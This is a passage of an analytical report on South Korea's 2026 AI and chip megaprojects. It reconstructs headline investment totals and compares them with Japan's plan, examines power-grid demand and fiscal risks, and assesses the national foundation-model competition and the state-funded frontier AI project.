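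The timescale is also unclear. Lee (2026) calls the plan a ten-year strategy in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a summary from Pusan National University. Spending 4,755 trillion won in ten years would mean spending about 475 trillion a year, roughly two thirds of the national government's annual budget. But Chey promised only that SK would invest more than 100 trillion won a year on average over the next decade. If SK stays close to that minimum, it will need about 20 years to spend its 2,100 trillion.

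Samil PwC lists the 1,461 trillion won from the government's announcement alongside the companies' 4,755 trillion and warns that they overlap. Adding them would count the southwestern factories and SK's first data centres twice. A better estimate is about 5,000 trillion won, which is the companies' 4,755 trillion plus roughly 220 trillion for the GS and Naver data centres and 30 trillion for chip research. This covers nearly everything announced that day, including the older plans.

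### Who pays, and what happens if companies slow down

The 1,461 trillion won would come mainly from companies. According to Samil PwC, they build the factories and data centres, while the state provides power, water, land, permits and tax relief. The clearest direct state contribution is 30 trillion won for chip research, about 2% of the total, paid at 2 trillion a year. By comparison, Japan's government might cover between a fifth and a third of its plan.

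The comparison understates what South Korea's government is taking on, because the published totals leave out most of the public infrastructure. Its promises include:

- transmission lines, substations and water supplies for the new sites
- special electricity tariffs for AI data centres
- permits that take less than half the usual time, which for an industrial complex can exceed ten years
- new company-led cities with looser planning rules, housing, schools and hospitals

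The government also promised to pass a law on special zones, with deregulation and incentives, by the end of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mega Special Zone Special Act to Be Enacted Within the Year*.

More public money could come from a proposed Future Response Fund, which would save some of the extra tax revenue from the chip boom and invest it in industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank in Washington, supports the idea on condition that the law defines "extra" revenue against a baseline of several years, limits yearly withdrawals and reduces commitments when chip revenue returns to normal. In August, *Korea's Future Fund Should Finance the Next Boom* (Castro and Kim, 2026) added that the fund should pay for shared facilities, such as pilot production lines, that companies and existing budgets are unlikely to cover.

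The companies can currently afford to spend heavily. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 107.4 trillion won, according to 虎嗅网's *韩国最高层押上800万亿韩元, 揭开存储繁荣背后的“窄化”风险* (2026). At that rate, Samsung's 2,655 trillion won pledge equals about six years of profit. But Samsung earned less than 7 trillion won in all of 2023, a terrible year for memory chips.

The announcement set no penalty for companies that build late or build less, and they could slow down fairly easily. The 200 trillion won cost of each southwestern factory must include machines that the companies would install over many years, so they could put up the buildings and wait for orders before buying most of the equipment. The supply agreements announced in San Francisco in July make a sudden stop less likely in the next few years, but they don't guarantee demand in the 2030s.

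A slowdown would cut the state's chip tax revenue and leave it with power lines and reservoirs that it had paid for but nobody needed yet. The Future Response Fund could help only if it had saved enough during the boom. A slowdown would also be the worst time to stop investing. Rhee Chang-yong, a former governor of the Bank of Korea, warned that Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly if they used their growing cash reserves to invest during a downturn (Lee, 2026, *Korea still riding AI investment supercycle, but risks are building*).

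Wang (2026), in *South Korea's AI memory push draws scrutiny from both Taiwan and China*, reported that critics in Taiwan and China doubted whether the memory market could absorb another large expansion. KEI's *Maximizing South Korea's AI Momentum* argues, by contrast, that South Korea would lose market share if it did not expand. Memory prices had risen by roughly 660% in a year, and at such prices, the paper argues, more customers will turn to the Chinese makers CXMT and YMTC, which plan to expand in 2027.

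That is a good argument for expanding Yongin quickly, but a weaker one for building in the southwest. Chey expects demand to exceed supply through 2027 (Moon, 2026, *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*), and the southwestern factories will probably open years after that.

### What 18.4 gigawatts means for the grid

South Korea's electricity demand peaks at around 100 gigawatts. Data centres drawing 18.4 gigawatts would add more than a sixth to that. The southwestern chip factories need another 6.3 gigawatts, which brings the increase to almost a quarter.

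Comparing the plan with peak demand makes it look easier than it is, because data centres run day and night. South Korea uses roughly 550 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 63 gigawatts. If the new centres drew 80% of their capacity on average, they would use 14.7 gigawatts, or 129 terawatt-hours a year. That would raise national consumption by about 23%, not counting the new chip factories.

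The government plans to power the data centres with renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuels. Its target is 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity, but a solar panel in South Korea produces only about 15% of its rated output on average. If all 100 gigawatts were solar, they would produce an average of 15 gigawatts, about the same as the 14.7 gigawatts the data centres would use, and nothing at night. Wind would help. Nuclear plants could run continuously, but meeting the full demand would take more than ten of the country's largest reactors, at 1.4 gigawatts each, and those take many years to build.

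The Korea Times reported that the energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, has so far promised the 6.3 gigawatts for the southwestern factories and just over 8 gigawatts for data centres. That covers the first phase but not the 10 gigawatts that SK wants to add by 2035.

Building outside the capital region makes the grid problem easier to manage, because the chip clusters around Seoul are already running short of power and water, but each new site still needs high-voltage lines and substations. The government plans to publish how much spare capacity its large substations have and to speed up grid assessments for data centres outside Seoul. These measures should steer companies towards the easier sites, but South Korea will still need to build more power plants. The first phase looks achievable, though it will probably be late. The full 18.4 gigawatts by 2035 seems unlikely unless the government also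 commits to much more generation very soon.

### The choice of the southwest

The southwest is a political stronghold of Lee's party, and 85% of voters there backed him in the 2025 presidential election. Opposition politicians asked whether the government chose the region for that reason. They argued that companies should decide where to build and doubted that the region had enough power, water, workers and suppliers. Others found it suspicious that two fierce rivals had picked the same region at the same time.

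The government says the area around Seoul has run out of room, while the southwest has plenty of renewable energy, which chipmakers' customers increasingly demand. The southwest has also long trailed the rest of the country economically and lacks large industrial centres. These are reasonable arguments for leaving the capital region, and the southwest's weaker economy is a fair reason for the state to favour it. But they don't explain why both companies needed to go there, and solar power alone is poorly suited to factories that run around the clock.

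Attracting workers may be a harder problem than politics. *'Race against time'* (Park, 2026) lists workers' reluctance to leave Seoul and scattered supply chains among the main hurdles. The planned company-led cities are meant to draw workers. In a separate article on regional technology hubs, ITIF warned that giving every region an advanced industry will not by itself create successful clusters, and advised concentrating resources in the most promising ones. On that view, having two chipmakers in one region could be an advantage, because suppliers and engineers could serve both.

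### A boom that may hide a narrower economy

On 14 September, the foundation raised a broader objection in *How South Korea Can Turn Its AI-Memory Boom Into Systemic Strength*, which 虎嗅网 carried in Chinese. Sejin Kim and Robert Atkinson, who wrote it, accept that the memory boom is real but fear that the rest of South Korea's industrial base could shrink at the same time, as China expands in the same industries.

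One index covers ten advanced industries, including electronics, cars, chemicals and machinery. In 2022 these made up 25.1% of South Korea's economy, a little over twice the world average. Between 2018 and 2022, South Korea's output in them grew by only $7.4 billion, while China's grew by $611.5 billion.

That contrast is weaker than it looks because the won lost about 15% of its value against the dollar over those years, while the yuan barely moved. If the figures use market exchange rates, as they appear to, South Korean output rose by about 20% in won. The paper also found that South Korea's relative position improved in seven of the ten industries. It treats the 2022 data as a baseline and uses newer trade figures to look for signs of change.

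In 2025, exports grew in only six of South Korea's 15 main product categories, and in the first seven months of 2026 chips accounted for about 73% of export growth. Soaring memory prices explain much of that share, which would be high even if every other industry were healthy. China's growing role as a supplier is more worrying. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of products for which China provides more than half of world exports rose from 192 to 315, and China is selling more of the machines and parts that other countries' factories depend on. Even if South Korea builds all its new chip plants, it could rely more heavily on China to equip and supply them.

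The megaprojects partly address this. They include centres for materials, parts and equipment in the southeast, and the government wants domestic companies to supply 50% of what the chip industry needs. Kim and Atkinson would still judge success by whether Korean suppliers win approval from demanding customers and start to export, rather than by total investment, and they would withdraw support from projects that fail. They also recommend bigger research tax credits for large companies and closer cooperation with Japan on chip materials and equipment. Such cooperation would suit both countries, but neither government's plan depends on it.

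### What had changed by December 2026

The clearest change by December was in exports, which were 93.7% higher in October than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Finance and Economy's *Current Economic Situation, November 2026* (2026). Facility investment, which is companies' spending on equipment, was up 10.1% on the year in September.

The government was moving more slowly. In September it had not yet decided the size or priorities of the Future Response Fund, which needed agreement between ministries and approval by the National Assembly. National statistics did not yet show a building boom. Construction output rose by 5.8% in September but was still 1.6% lower than a year earlier.

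## How the total of 7,300 trillion won can be reached

Handelsblatt's headline figure combines plans that were never meant to be added together, and any account of how the newspaper reached it is a reconstruction. The simplest way to reconstruct it is to subtract Japan's plan from the total and look for a South Korean figure that matches the remainder.

### Converting the yen

In June, 안 converted Japan's plan to about 3,500 trillion won. The column *370조엔 vs 4755조원* (2026), published in the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스 on 1 July, gave a figure of 3,532 trillion won. Subtracting 3,500 trillion from 7,300 trillion leaves 3,800 trillion won for South Korea.

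Both conversions were out of date by the time Handelsblatt published. The Direction générale du Trésor lists rates of 159.9 yen and 1,437 won to the dollar for 31 July. The weekly changes it lists imply rates of 163.7 yen and 1,464.5 won on 24 July, the day of the San Francisco summit. One yen then bought 8.95 won, down from about 9.55 in the July column. At that rate Japan's plan is worth 3,310 trillion won, which leaves 3,990 trillion for South Korea. The yen's fall against the won had reduced the value of Japan's plan by more than 220 trillion won in about three weeks.

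The exact day chosen for the exchange rate makes little difference here. On 30 July the yen jumped after traders reported that Japan had intervened in the currency market, but the won rose too. At the rates of 31 July, Japan's plan comes to 3,325 trillion won, almost the same as a week earlier.

At the exchange rates of 24 July, 7,300 trillion won is about $5.0 trillion. That is slightly more than the $4.8 trillion at Jung's rate, because the won strengthened in July. The French bulletin's conversions imply about 186 yen to the euro, which makes the total roughly €4.4 trillion.

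### Which South Korean totals fit

The table adds Japan's plan to each South Korean total, in trillions of won. The last column also includes the $950 billion of deals from the summit. *국내 기업·글로벌 빅테크, 9500억달러 AI 반도체 협력 추진한다* (유, 2026) converts this to 1,391 trillion won.

| South Korean total | With Japan at 3,532 | With Japan at 3,310 | With Japan at 3,310 and the July deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (four southwestern chip factories) | 4,332 | 4,110 | 5,501 |
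| 1,461 (the government's itemised plan) | 4,993 | 4,771 | 6,162 |
| 1,558 (the presidential office's total) | 5,090 | 4,868 | 6,259 |
| 2,500 (박's total) | 6,032 | 5,810 | 7,201 |
| 3,755 (all of Samsung's pledge and SK Hynix's chip plants) | 7,287 | 7,065 | 8,456 |
| 4,755 (everything Samsung and SK pledged) | 8,287 | 8,065 | 9,456 |

The closest match is 7,287 trillion won. It includes Samsung's 2,655 trillion and the 1,100 trillion that SK Hynix plans to spend on chips, but not the 1,000 trillion that SK wants to spend on data centres, a split reported in *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026). This would be an odd way to add up AI spending, because it leaves out SK's AI data centres but counts Samsung's phone displays and ships.

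The other near match, 7,201 trillion won, combines 박's total with the July deals. A newspaper might well have added these in the week of the summit, but it would have counted chip sales as investment. The government's total is far too low even with the deals added. The most obvious figure to use is the 4,755 trillion won that 파이낸셜뉴스 set beside Japan's plan in its headline, but using it gives a total 10% to 14% too high.

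That overshoot may come from rounding. A German newspaper is more likely to have worked in dollars or euros than in won. Kim's conversion of 29 June implies 1,544 won to the dollar. At that rate, the two headline plans, 3,532 and 4,755 trillion won, total about $5.4 trillion. If Handelsblatt wrote "more than $5 trillion" and someone converted $5 trillion into won in late July, the result would be about 7,320 trillion won. This is a guess, but it seems the most natural explanation because it uses the two best-known figures and leaves nothing out.

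The near matches in the table are weak evidence. If 18 sums were spread evenly over a range this wide, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one fell within 1.5% of 7,300 trillion won.

### Number words, double counting and sales

German number words make figures of this size easy to get wrong. A German "Billion" is an English trillion, and a "Billiarde" is a thousand times larger. trend.at's *Südkorea will Milliarden in Chips und KI stecken* (2026) put South Korea's plan at more than "eine Billiarde Won", or about €569 billion, while Yang used the English "quadrillion" for the same number. Handelsblatt's figure in German would be 7,3 Billiarden or 7.300 Billionen won.

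An English reader could take "7.300 Billionen" for 7.3 trillion won, because Germans use a full stop to separate thousands. The mistake would be easy to miss, since 7.3 trillion won looks reasonable as South Korea's AI budget for a year, while most errors by a factor of a thousand produce absurd results. Large conversion errors do appear in print, as in an article from Herald Corp, a South Korean publisher, that gave public support of more than 200 billion won for domestic AI models as $7.35 billion, when the correct figure is around $140 million. But a mistake over number words can't explain a difference of a tenth between Handelsblatt's total and another sum.

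Double counting can inflate the total, because the southwestern chip factories and SK's first data centres appear in both the company pledges and the national plan. Adding the two totals gives 6,216 trillion won, about 1,200 trillion too much.

A later announcement makes the problem worse. The Korea Times' *Conglomerates to invest $201.7 bil. in southeast for AI, SMR sectors* (2026) reported that four business groups, including Samsung and SK, plan to invest 312 trillion won in the southeast. Samsung's 2,655 trillion already includes 60 trillion for the southeast, and some of the 312 trillion is for small nuclear reactors and the space industry. Japan has a similar overlap. Keidanren, the country's main business federation, responded to the government's plan by setting a target of 250 trillion yen for private capital investment, and a new factory could count towards both.

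The July deals, by contrast, are mostly agreements to sell chips. When Nvidia pays SK Hynix for memory, SK Hynix can use the money to build a factory, so adding the sale to the factory's cost counts that money twice. The deals help investors judge whether SK Hynix can afford its plans, but they are not extra investment.

Even the won value of the deals is uncertain. 신 (2026), in *韓, 빅테크와 9500억달러 'AI 동맹'*, converted the same $950 billion to 1,375 trillion won, 16 trillion less than 유. The gap comes entirely from the exchange rate and is larger than the 9.4 trillion won AI budget that 김 reported for 2027.

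### The total per year

Japan's plan covers about 15 years, so it averages 24.7 trillion yen, or $151 billion, a year. South Korea's timescale is unclear. If the 3,990 trillion won left for South Korea is spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 200 trillion to 400 trillion won a year. Together, the two countries would then invest about $290 billion to $420 billion a year.

虎嗅网's *三星与SK集团宣布4755万亿韩元投资计划 聚焦AI与半导体* (2026) put the Samsung and SK pledges at about 1.6 times South Korea's 2025 GDP. Spread over 20 years, they would average about 8% of that GDP a year, which is still an enormous amount for two business groups but not physically impossible.

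### AI only

The share of the total that counts as AI spending depends mainly on whether chip factories are included. The estimates below are in trillions of won, at the exchange rates of 24 July.

| What counts as AI | South Korea | Japan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, data centres and all chip factories | 4,830 | 1,200 | 6,030 |
| AI and data centres, without chip factories | 1,240 | 590 | 1,830 |

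The broad South Korean figure is the roughly 5,000 trillion won announced in June, minus about 170 trillion for displays, batteries and ships. It overstates AI spending, since many memory chips go into phones and ordinary computers. The narrow figure combines the SK, GS and Naver data centres with the 20 trillion won programme for AI in manufacturing. It is slightly too low because it leaves out Samsung's data centres and its production line for humanoid robots. 第一财经's *超4755万亿韩元，韩国押注争夺AI产业主导权* (2026) mentions these but doesn't give separate sums for them.

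Even the broad definition gives a figure about 1,300 trillion won below Handelsblatt's total. However the newspaper calculated it, the 7,300 trillion won must therefore include spending on other industries, chip sales or some double counting. Excluding chip factories, AI spending in these plans is about a quarter of that total.

### Public money only

Governments provide much less. The 9.4 trillion won for 2027 appears to come from the science ministry's budget of 29.7 trillion, so other ministries may be adding to it. METI's request for AI, chips and robots would add about 18 trillion won. Together they come to roughly $19 billion a year, or 4% to 7% of the annual totals above. Japan's proposed extra 10 trillion yen a year would raise the public share considerably, but it covers far more than AI.

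The Italian trade agency ITA quotes South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying earlier in 2026 that a frontier model, one able to compete with the world's best, would need 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at a cost of about 3.5 trillion won. He was still trying to persuade budget officials to fund this. Handelsblatt's total would pay for that many chips about 2,000 times over.

### Compared with American companies

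When they reported results in early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast combined capital spending of about $500 billion for the year. That excludes Microsoft and Oracle, which also run very large cloud businesses. The three American companies planned to spend more in 2026 than South Korea and Japan together would invest in a year, even on the faster schedule.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and Japan's plan includes medicines and video games. Data centres are a better match, since American cloud companies don't build memory factories. If South Korea spends 1,240 trillion won over ten years and Japan spends 590 trillion over 15, the two countries would together spend about $110 billion a year on AI and data centres, a little over a fifth of what the three companies forecast.

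第一财经 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $4 trillion to $8 trillion worldwide over five years, or $800 billion to $1.6 trillion a year. Handelsblatt's $5 trillion falls within that range only because it covers a much longer period. South Korea could fall further behind in data centres, but it also gains from the American boom because some of that spending pays for Korean memory.

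### What investment totals can measure

Mark Esposito and Bruno Sergi doubt that any of these comparisons explain much. In an essay for E-International Relations, which also ran in Japan Herald in June 2026 as *AI as Statecraft*, they call investment figures, processor counts and patent filings "proxies, not explanations". They think the more important question is how governments get people and companies to use AI.

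They reason that a company adopting AI captures only part of the benefit to the economy, so companies left to themselves will adopt it too slowly. Asian governments treat this as a coordination problem for the state to solve. China, for example, wants AI devices and agents to reach 90% penetration in six sectors by 2030. Esposito and Sergi also cite research in which the share of workers who often use AI rose from roughly 12% in mid-2024 to 26% in late 2025, which corresponds to 1.4% to 2.8% higher output.

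Handelsblatt's total is a poor measure of how much South Korea benefits from using AI. A factory that makes memory for data centres in Texas adds hundreds of trillions of won to the total without making South Korean offices more productive. A hospital in Busan that runs an existing open-weight model adds almost nothing, even though its patients might benefit. Spending is also a poor guide to the quality of models. By the essay's figures, Chinese models had come within 2.7% of the best American ones on a public ranking, despite China's disadvantage in computing power.

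But adoption doesn't explain AI power very well either. Esposito and Sergi put the share of people using generative AI at 61% in Singapore and 28.3% in the United States, but the United States builds the strongest models. Widespread use helps a country's own economy, but its leverage over other countries depends more on what it can supply, which takes factories, data centres and a great deal of money. Investment is a relevant measure because Handelsblatt's argument is about becoming essential to the United States and offering Asia an alternative, though memory output and gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation would be better.

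Investment totals can also influence other companies' decisions. Esposito and Sergi describe South Korea's public AI spending as a "credibility signal" to private actors. A supplier deciding whether to open a plant in Gwangju will care whether Samsung has committed to going there. But the companies' statements about location are less firm than the headline suggests. Samsung called the southwest only a "candidate site" and SK spoke of a location "that meets requirements", according to Asia Media Centre's *South Korea bets big on AI and chips*.

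## Korea's own AI models and the contrast with Japan

Handelsblatt's third claim, that South Korea emphasises its own AI models, concerns a very small part of the 7,300 trillion won. The state's main programme for such models will get 4.7 trillion won in 2027. That is half of the science ministry's AI budget, but only about 0.3% of the spending the government itemised in June for its three megaprojects. The claim looks much stronger when the programme is compared with the ministry's budget than with the megaprojects.

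### A competition with eliminations

The Ministry of Science and ICT opened its national foundation model project in 2025, after a more conventional plan failed. The government had wanted to build a 2.5 trillion won computing centre with a private partner, but nobody bid in either of two rounds, partly because it insisted on a 51% stake, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit*. The ministry tried to make the model project's rules suit the market better.

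Fifteen teams applied and the ministry picked five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (owned by a video game company) and the start-up Upstage. Each team is a consortium of companies, universities and research institutes. The state lends them Nvidia processors, helps with training data and subsidises wages. In return, the teams must train their models from scratch in South Korea. According to IVA's *All In*, the performance target is at least 95% of the level of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. Because the target rises as the leading models improve, a team can improve quickly and still fall further behind it.

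In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, then admitted another start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place. In August it eliminated Motif too, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still competing in the third stage in October. The ministry raised its support from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors per team in the first half of the year to about 1,000 in the second.

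The August evaluation had 100 points. The breakdown comes from 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Highest score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international set of tests | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| A Korean state agency's tests of maths, knowledge, safety, Korean and other skills | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
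| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG AI Research, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG AI Research, 7.6 | 7.03 |

Motif came first on the only international test but lost overall. The best and worst teams were just 4 points apart across both sets of tests, compared with 5 points in the user scores and 2.4 in the expert scores. A low score from users could therefore cancel out a lead on the tests, and the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif's problem was usability.

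Choosing this way is reasonable if the aim is AI that Koreans will actually use. SK Telecom has already deployed its model commercially on a large scale, and Upstage has put its own into the web portal Daum. The choice is harder to defend if the aim is a model that could replace an American one in an emergency, because the model's ability would then matter more than its existing customers.

The ministry plans to cut one more team. Korean press reports give different dates, but according to the more detailed ones, the third evaluation should finish around February 2027. The two finalists would each get 1,000 processors throughout 2027.

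### What counts as built from scratch

The requirement to train from scratch caused the competition's first big dispute. Under the ministry's minimum definition, developers must start with random weights and do the training themselves. They may copy a published architecture, the plan for how a network's parts connect, but may not load weights that someone else trained.

Shortly before the January evaluation, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one, because some of the weights looked alike. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Naver's model read images through an encoder, a component that turns pictures into numbers a language model can process, and the encoder's weights came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard part and that the core of the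 model was its own. The ministry eliminated the entry for failing the independence requirement, although its scores were high enough to go through.

After the first round, the ministry raised the points for independence and practical use from 10 to 15. In August, the outside experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence.

How much a borrowed encoder matters depends on why the country wants its own model. Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded, so using the encoder did little to weaken South Korea's secure access to AI. Defence officials might still object to a Chinese component that nobody in Seoul had trained. If the aim is to build skills, the drawback is that the team did not learn to make an encoder itself. The ministry's rule is stricter than secure access requires, but it may be too loose for defence, because a model with entirely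 Korean weights can still have learned from text generated by foreign models.

### How good the models are

All four models in the August evaluation scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif 3, from the team that left the competition, scored 47, which put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The points in the table appear to be the index score divided by four. On that basis, the four teams averaged about 38, and the three that stayed in the competition averaged about 35.

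In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's leading model a score of 65 in November. Motif 3 reached about 72% of that score, and the other three Korean models averaged about 54%. The target was 95%, or almost 62 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Korean models, which are three months older, but the rules provide for a comparison with recent releases.

The nine models ahead of Motif 3 in August were all American or Chinese. The ministry said the gap to the best models had narrowed since the first stage, which may well be true. But it has made catching up with the best Chinese open-weight models the goal of a much larger programme, so it evidently thinks Korean models still lag behind them.

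The four teams averaged 38% on the international index but 87% of the available points on the Korean state agency's tests. When every team scores that high, the ministry can learn little from a test about which model is best.

The teams have been trying to catch up by building larger models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026). Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, called a large increase in size unavoidable and said that small models could not close the gap with the big foreign companies. Size isn't enough, since A.X K2 scored below Motif 3 on the index. Larger models are also expensive to run. Even at one byte per parameter, A.X K2 needs at least four B200 processors just to hold its weights.

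The government originally planned to release the winning models as open source to the whole Korean AI industry, and it considered each team's plans for openness when choosing the teams. A Korean company could then run a national model on its own machines without asking LG or SK Telecom for permission, although how freely it could sell products built on that model would depend on the exact licence.

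### A second programme for a frontier model

In October the ministry announced a separate "frontier AI" project for 2027. Ryu said the government and companies agreed that competition had entered a completely different phase since April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model known for finding security flaws in software. Companies in the national competition told the ministry that 1,000 processors each would not be enough to reach that level and that the country should pool its resources.

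The state plans to take a 4.7 trillion won equity stake in whoever builds the model. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that 3.9 trillion won of this was for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and 0.8 trillion for training data. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported more exact figures from the September budget bill.

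| Item | Trillion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 processors of Vera Rubin class | 3.850 | 82% |
| About a trillion tokens of high-quality training data | 0.800 | 17% |
| Training for AI specialists | 0.025 | 1% |
| Total | 4.675 | 100% |

The total is why some reports give 4.6 trillion won and others 4.7 trillion. More than four fifths of the money would go to an American company for processors, although the programme is meant to promote national independence in AI.

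Nvidia would receive at most that 82%. The budget is 385 million won, or about $285,000, per processor, which almost certainly covers complete systems with networking and cooling. Some of that money would therefore go to other suppliers, and some would return to South Korea, because Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. But the project would be just as dependent on American approval, since the US government could block the shipment whoever makes the memory.

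The data is expensive too. At 0.8 won per token (a word or a fragment of one), a 100,000-word book would cost roughly 100,000 won, or about $75. The state must therefore be planning to buy carefully prepared or specialist material, and the developer would have to collect most of its training text more cheaply.

### Who would own it

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier work to the two finalists of the national competition. Giving two chosen companies ten times as many processors would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided to hold a separate call for applicants and to buy shares instead of giving a grant. Ryu added that the public could then share in any profits.

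Companies would have to invest as well. At the hearing described in 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the private share at 11 trillion won, on top of about 5 trillion from the state. He feared that a company with 16 trillion won in capital would amount to a monopoly privilege, and that the government would pressure businesses to pay. Bae also admitted that some meetings about the project had no minutes.

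If ownership were proportional to the money contributed, the state would own about 31% of such a company, much less than the 51% that put off bidders for the computing centre. Investors would still want to know how they would earn a return. A company that publishes its model's weights can't charge much for access, because competitors can offer the same model at close to the cost of running it. Keeping the weights secret would earn the company more but do less for the rest of the Korean industry. The government has not settled this, and 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still didn't know how the state would select them or what they could gain.

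The ministry intended to open the call as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The finalists of the national competition might get some preference, but Ryu wants other companies, including start-ups, to have a fair chance, so Motif and Naver could get another chance.

### What parliament approved

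The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Total spending will be 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than in the original 2026 budget, largely because the chip boom has raised tax revenue.

The science ministry keeps the 9.4 trillion won for AI that the government had requested. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) lists 4.6 trillion won for the frontier model's processors, data and specialists, and 0.8 trillion won for the ministry's part of the three megaprojects.

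| Purpose | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Leading models and related technology, including the frontier project | 5.59 |
| AI services and their use | 1.86 |
| Education, international cooperation and access to AI | 1.17 |
| Data centre technology, physical AI and AI chips | 0.80 |

The 9.4 trillion won was 57% of the AI spending in the bill, so all ministries together had about 16.5 trillion.

이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September that the frontier stake would come from the new Future Response Fund. Lawmakers agreed to create the fund but cut its programmes from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026). Much of that cut came from moving 11 programmes, including child allowances and grants for marriage and childbirth, to other parts of the budget. The frontier project remained more or less intact.

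The money is available, but the developer, the ownership structure and the selection criteria were still undecided in the autumn. Ryu's aim is more modest than the official talk of a world-leading model. On 2 October he told reporters it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He thought the combined public and private money could get South Korea close to the best Chinese open models.

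### The American order of June 2026

The best argument for a domestic model comes from the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic immediately blocked every user in the world, including Americans, according to 이 in the newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check its users' nationality. South Korea lost access even though it is a US ally.

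The interruption seems to have been temporary. On 9 November, Anthropic (2026) announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that a newer version of Fable was generally available and that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department formally withdrew its June order, and on what conditions. The US government now checks leading models before their release, which gives it a regular opportunity to intervene.

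Even a short interruption would have been serious for a Korean bank that had built its customer service on Fable 5. Switching to another American model would have left the bank exposed to the same legal power. It could have run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could have switched that model off. A Korean model would have offered the same protection, but in August it would probably have been weaker.

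A domestic model is therefore worth paying extra for mainly where a Chinese one is unacceptable. The obvious users are the armed forces, the intelligence services and parts of the government, which may worry about hidden behaviour that nobody can find by inspecting the weights. They might manage with a good model well short of the frontier for translation or sorting documents. In cyber defence, however, being a year behind could be dangerous if the attackers' model finds flaws that the defenders' model misses. This is the strongest reason to attempt something as ambitious as the frontier project.

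Bae made a broader argument in September, saying that South Korea needs a sovereign frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations (The Korea Herald, *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model*, 2026). Ha Jung-woo, who used to lead AI research at Naver, has compared foreign control of AI to imperialism, and he thinks that foreign models cannot fully absorb Korean law, culture and values. Retraining an open-weight model would fix much of that gap, as it would with the name of the East Sea.

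### Objections

Many Korean start-ups thought from the beginning that the country would waste money on foundation models. According to The Diplomat, most start-ups in 2025 considered the race to build them lost and preferred to build products for medicine, law and finance on top of American models, which they saw as cheap tools rather than a threat. They also feared that the state would favour big companies, because President Lee had chosen Ha from Naver as his AI adviser and Bae from LG as science minister. The results so far only partly confirm this fear. Naver was eliminated in the first round and the start-up Upstage is still competing, but LG has survived every cut.

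At Nam's exchange rate, 16 trillion won is about $12 billion, roughly a fortieth of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Much of their spending goes on serving customers rather than training, so the real disadvantage is smaller, but it remains. If the Korean company gets its processors in late 2027 and trains for several months, its model will be competing with the Chinese models of 2028.

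The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese developers already offer open-weight models for free. The government describes a national model as an "AI highway" that every start-up can use, but start-ups can already use the Chinese models. If the frontier project succeeds on Ryu's terms, South Korea will have spent 16 trillion won on something close to what Koreans can download at no cost.

One decent reply is that Chinese developers may stop publishing their best weights, or Beijing may forbid it, and a country that waits until then will need years to build its own models. Another is that engineers learn to train large models only by training them. Those engineers can also adapt foreign models, check them for hidden problems and build the robot models that the government wants, and these skills would remain useful even if the frontier model disappointed. Both replies support keeping several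 capable teams in the country, but they don't show that one very large model is the best way to spend the money.

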